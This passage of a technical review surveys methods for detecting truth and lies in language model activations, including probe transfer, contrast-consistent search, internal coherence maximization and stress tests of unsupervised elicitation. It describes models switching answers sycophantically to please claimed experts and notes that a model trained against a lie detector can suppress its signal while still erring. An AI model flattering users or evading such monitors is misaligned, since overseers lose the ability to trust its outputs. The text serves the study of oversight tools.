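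The researchers also compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. Probes restricted to a few activations mostly used different ones for different tasks.

Low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one probe has the weights (1, 10) and another has (1, −10). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so they appear to be almost exact opposites. But if the second activation hardly varies, only the first affects the ranking, and the two probes give nearly identical results. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

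similarity = *w*₁ᵀ*Σw*₂ / √((*w*₁ᵀ*Σw*₁)(*w*₂ᵀ*Σw*₂))

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two probes' weights and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If the activations in the example are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the corrected similarity is +0.98. In the study's tests, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But it can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on that task.

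#### Lies that other probes miss

Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five types of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others but failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

The first dataset contains sycophantic answers. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then received it again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies.

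A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth, far below chance, because the training labels marked true statements as lies. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, but someone using it on an unlabelled task wouldn't know to reverse them. They would trust wrong answers more than right ones, which would do more harm than using a detector that performed at chance.

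The failure on sycophancy appears to come partly from post-training. Probes trained on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A detector fitted before post-training may therefore need refitting afterwards. A detector also loses its value as evidence if developers train the model against it, because the model can learn to suppress the signal while still making the errors.

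#### Harder questions about familiar facts

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement while keeping the subject the same. The simplest statements place one city in a country. Harder ones give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the probe trained on the easier task didn't detect. A list of two hardly requires counting, which may be why the two tasks produce different signals.

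In arithmetic, a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. The model's internal signals may carry less information about errors on the harder task, since even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59 with one prompt.

Seemingly minor choices of layer and prompt also affected transfer. Early-layer probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in middle layers. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of only presenting the statement, also changed the direction the probe learned.

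These results don't necessarily conflict with the success of the quirky probes. Larger numbers or less famous cities make a question harder without changing the method for answering it, while counting adds a new kind of step. Work beyond human ability may be harder in both ways. The counting results also have limits. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, harder statements were longer, and Poulis and colleagues tested the probes on statements the researchers had written, not on the models' own answers.

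#### Recent attempts

Studies from late 2026 still report uneven transfer, even between fairly similar tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and applied them to HaluEval without refitting. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. HaluEval is an easy test, since PARALLAX showed that wording alone can separate the dataset's right and wrong answers almost perfectly.

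*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tried to improve transfer with small non-linear probes. These probes usually transferred better than linear ones, but reached only 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

How well probes transfer to other datasets can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common class. A Llama model's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on others. A Gemma model's probes had the largest advantage on their own datasets, but on average did worse than the baseline on others.

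*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a much better result. Its detectors use a model's response to perturbations, and the researchers trained them on questions about scientists. Without refitting, the detectors reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on 849 questions from other domains, compared with 0.61 for SAPLMA, the early neural network probe. They did better on the new questions than on the original ones, so the new errors may have been easier to detect. The test also changed only the subject matter, since both sets of questions ask for facts about particular people or things.

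### Training on many domains

A probe trained on one task may fail on another even if the tasks share a truth direction, because training may find a direction that works only on the first task. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains at once, including sycophancy and the reversed lies, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. After removing that probe's direction from the activations, they found others that worked across all domains and some that worked on only one.

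This is convincing evidence that a shared direction exists for those domains. But the probe was trained on labelled examples from all of them, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new domain. Classifiers trained on attribution graphs had the same limitation.

Leaving a task out of training is a better test. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven tasks and tested them on the seventh. Performance fell substantially whichever task they left out. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best combination of the other six tasks' probes. That combination still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task alone, so the seventh task's direction wasn't just a mixture of the other six.

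Six tasks may be too few. Ying and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and others in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. Broader training probably helps, at least when the new task resembles some of the training tasks. Ying and colleagues recommend it, but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

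In all of these tests, researchers had labels for the task they left out, so they could see whether transfer had worked. A few graded answers from a new task would also show whether a detector's scores need reversing. Without graded answers, people have to judge how closely the new task resembles the old ones, and the city-counting results show that an apparent resemblance can be misleading.

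## Searching for truth in activations with no labels at all

The probes for quirky models learned from easy questions with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without known answers. They reasoned that the probe could learn from rules of logic instead, because truth follows these rules and few other features of a text do. Their main rule is that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

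### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Are cats mammals?" this gives one true text and one false text, and nobody marks which is which.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
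4. Train a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Call the two numbers *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".
5. To answer a question, average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

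The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. It would be zero for a probe that gave every text 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The sum is 1.1, so the first term is 0.1², or 0.01. The second term is 0.2², or 0.04, which makes the total loss 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5 and zero for outputs of 1 and 0.

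If "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is again 0.05, so it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so the reported accuracy could never fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels. If two statements that the probe puts in opposite groups are joined with "and", the combined statement must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

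Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of two-choice questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

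Flagging the answers that contradict the probe would not be very precise, because the probe is only four percentage points more accurate than the model. If the two disagreed on 20% of questions, the probe would be right on 12% and the model on 8%, so two in five flags would be false alarms.

#### Misleading prompts

CCS looked more useful when something had disturbed the model's output. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). With that gap, if the probe and the model disagreed on 25% of questions, the model would be wrong in about three in four of those disagreements.

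It's less clear what the experiment shows about hidden knowledge. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depends on which part of the model is probed. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The robust probe used the encoder's hidden states. The accuracy of a probe on the decoder's hidden states fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of the model's outputs.

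Another test supports the claim that CCS doesn't just recover the model's output. Burns and colleagues used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, and arranged the prompt so that the model's output at the last token should reveal little about the answer. On product reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a score computed from that output.

### Which part of the loss matters

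A simpler method does almost as well as CCS. It subtracts the "No" hidden state from the "Yes" hidden state for each question, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component), and divides the questions into two groups along it. It averaged 70.1% in the same tests without checking whether probabilities add up to 1.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn to see why. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B, averaged over 30 random sets of starting weights.

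| Statements | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Product reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which encodes the logical rule, matters much less than the confidence term. A linear probe can give confident answers only along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term favours the most prominent differences. CCS seems to find truth mainly when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts.

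Results can also change with the starting weights. On one set of inference questions, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Schouten and Bloem propose a version that looks for directions in which the two hidden states of a pair cancel out relative to how much they vary. It can be solved exactly, so the starting weights no longer matter, and accuracy is similar. They conclude that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs fail to isolate a single feature. An exact solution doesn't fix this, because it may correspond to the wrong feature.

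### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a character called Alice would answer "Yes", a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe.

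A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers by replacing both of its outputs *p* with 1 − *p* wherever its answer differs from the desired one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the two pairs' sums differ from 1 by the same amount. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry by squaring the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Both pairs then have a total loss of 0.02, so the changed probe has the same loss as the original, whatever answers it gives.

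These proofs show that unwanted probes exist, but most of them may be impossible to express as linear probes on real activations, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

They began by ending each film-review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. They then replaced the random word with a more natural addition, a sentence saying that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, again chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information.

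A subtler version of the prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, refused to classify any text as being about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they classified other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their starting weights. The other two unsupervised methods remained accurate in this version.

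The distraction had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect, and the subtler version had none. They also acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matches the one in Alice's opinion.

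Requiring a probe to satisfy more rules of logic might exclude probes that track random words, but it probably wouldn't exclude one that tracks a consistent person's beliefs. If Alice believes two statements, she should also believe the statement that joins them with "and". The label-free way of telling the true group from the false one would therefore work just as well for a probe that tracks Alice's beliefs. Such a probe would be the human simulator from the vault example, but learned without labels.

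Labels don't completely remove the problem either. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labelled general questions to find a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that instructed the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction wouldn't just follow the model's behaviour. Then they replayed a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras in which a model ends up describing itself as a god. The direction still separated true answers from false ones on general questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the true and false answers switched ends. So even if labels show which end of a direction means "true" at the start of a conversation, that end may not mean "true" later.

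### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. The score of a set is

score = *α* Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − contradictions

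Here *y*ᵢ is the label of example *x*ᵢ, and *α* is a constant, initially 50. To get the probability of a label, the researchers show the model the other examples with their labels and ask it to label this one. If there are four examples and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the logarithms add up to −0.42. If it gives each label only 0.6, they add up to −2.04, so the first set of labels scores higher. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the score penalizes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true.

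Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It gives random labels to about eight examples, then repeatedly picks another example and chooses the label to which the model gives the higher probability, given the other labeled examples. It repairs any contradictions this creates and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on.

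Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on these labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of CCS and of the same models fine-tuned on external labels. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses, and the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless one in each pair.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
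| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgments) |

ICM retrained the model, while CCS fitted one linear probe to a fixed model. ICM's lead over CCS therefore doesn't show that outputs contain more information about truth than activations do.

ICM also worked on a task people do badly. People were right about 60% of the time when asked which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% from training on correct answers. At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

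The researchers also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They secretly preferred any poem that contained the word "sun", and ICM did no better than guessing because the model had no reason to connect that word with a poem's quality. Much like CCS, ICM can therefore bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. A widespread misconception could also pass its test, because labels that consistently follow the misconception would predict one another well.

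#### Attempts to repeat the results

Some of ICM's success seems to come from the test questions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One method takes the model's first guesses, removes contradictions by keeping the most confident guess, and fine-tunes the model on the result. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this worked almost as well as training on correct answers.

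It didn't on TruthfulQA, but ICM's result there may be inflated. The consistency rule used the answer key to group responses that share the same correct label. For example, several cities might all be wrong answers to the same question. If the model identifies one of them as wrong, the rule labels the others as wrong too.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would have required the correct answers, which someone using ICM on an ungradable task would not have.

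### A stress test

Most tests of unsupervised methods have used unusually favourable data, in which truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested a range of methods on them with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

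The methods included CCS, the principal-component probe and bootstrapping, which feeds a model's own guesses back to it as examples and takes less compute than ICM, the method it replaces. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used the test labels to decide which direction meant "true" for the unsupervised probes, so some of these probes could do worse in real use than the results suggest.

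#### Features more prominent than truth

In one task, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem and had to pick the right one. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when they instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

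Real data can contain such features without anyone adding them. For statements by politicians, the labels from almost every method agreed more closely with whether the statement was left-wing or right-wing than with whether it was factually correct, even though the prompt asked about factual correctness. For online comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as closely.

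#### Mostly correct answers

Error detection normally involves unbalanced data, since a useful model gets most questions right. This could undermine step 3 of CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the texts that call a claim true are right and all those that call it false are wrong. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the words "true" and "false".

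On mathematics solutions, CCS and the principal-component probe got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as before, or better, when the training solutions were all wrong, even though the same argument applies to that case.

A more realistic task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. These figures may be somewhat too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a detector could score higher by recognising that model's commands.

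#### Questions without an answer

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no correct label. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low truth scores and the political claims scores in between. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the variance in all the scores comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

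share = ½Var(*G*) / (½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*₍G₎ − *μ*₍P₎)²)

*G* and *P* are the scores for mathematics and politics, and *μ*₍G₎ and *μ*₍P₎ are their averages. If every politics score equals the average mathematics score, the share is 1. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the methods that worked without labels for the task reached a share of 60%. If the two sets of scores had equal averages, a share of 60% would mean that the political scores still had two-thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes the different ways the methods failed. Some of the unsupervised techniques had only learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.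 A user who saw only bootstrapping's confident scores could not tell that the political questions were different in kind.

#### Two partial remedies

One possible remedy is to combine many probes, since some of them may track truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In one version, each probe counted positively or negatively depending on whether it agreed with the others on most examples. In another, its weight depended on how well it classified the easy labelled statements. They also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

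These methods sometimes helped. Ensembles of principal components were the only ones to follow factual correctness more than political leaning on the politicians' statements. But they didn't avoid toxicity on the online comments, and no method did reliably well on all three challenges. The study tested only some of the available methods and left out fine-tuning. Mixing mathematics with politics is also artificial, since the two are so easy to tell apart.

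### Why these failures are silent

Suppose a bank uses CCS to look for errors in economic forecasts that nobody can check yet, but the probe has learned to detect whether a forecast agrees with the consensus. Its loss is low because its outputs for each pair add up to 1 and its answers are confident. It may also have passed a test on mathematics problems, where no consensus interfered. The probe would flag unusual but correct forecasts and miss conventional mistakes, and everything the bank can measure would look the same as if it worked. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

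Some checks on a probe don't require knowing the correct answers. One is to change something that can't affect the truth, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt, and see whether the probe's answers change. This would have exposed the probes that followed Alice, but it only covers features that somebody thinks to vary. Another is to retrain the probe from different starting weights, which can reveal a problem if the results disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the probe is sound, since the probes consistently followed Alice when the prompt stated her opinion outright. A user can also include questions known to have no answer, and distrust a method that scores them confidently.

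A few questions with known answers would reveal the crudest failures, but they would not reveal a probe that has learned what people believe rather than what is true. Detecting such a probe requires questions that people first got wrong and later corrected, which are rare. The physics problems in which GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in the specialists' solutions are one example. A probe that classified the original mistakes as true would probably be tracking human opinion.
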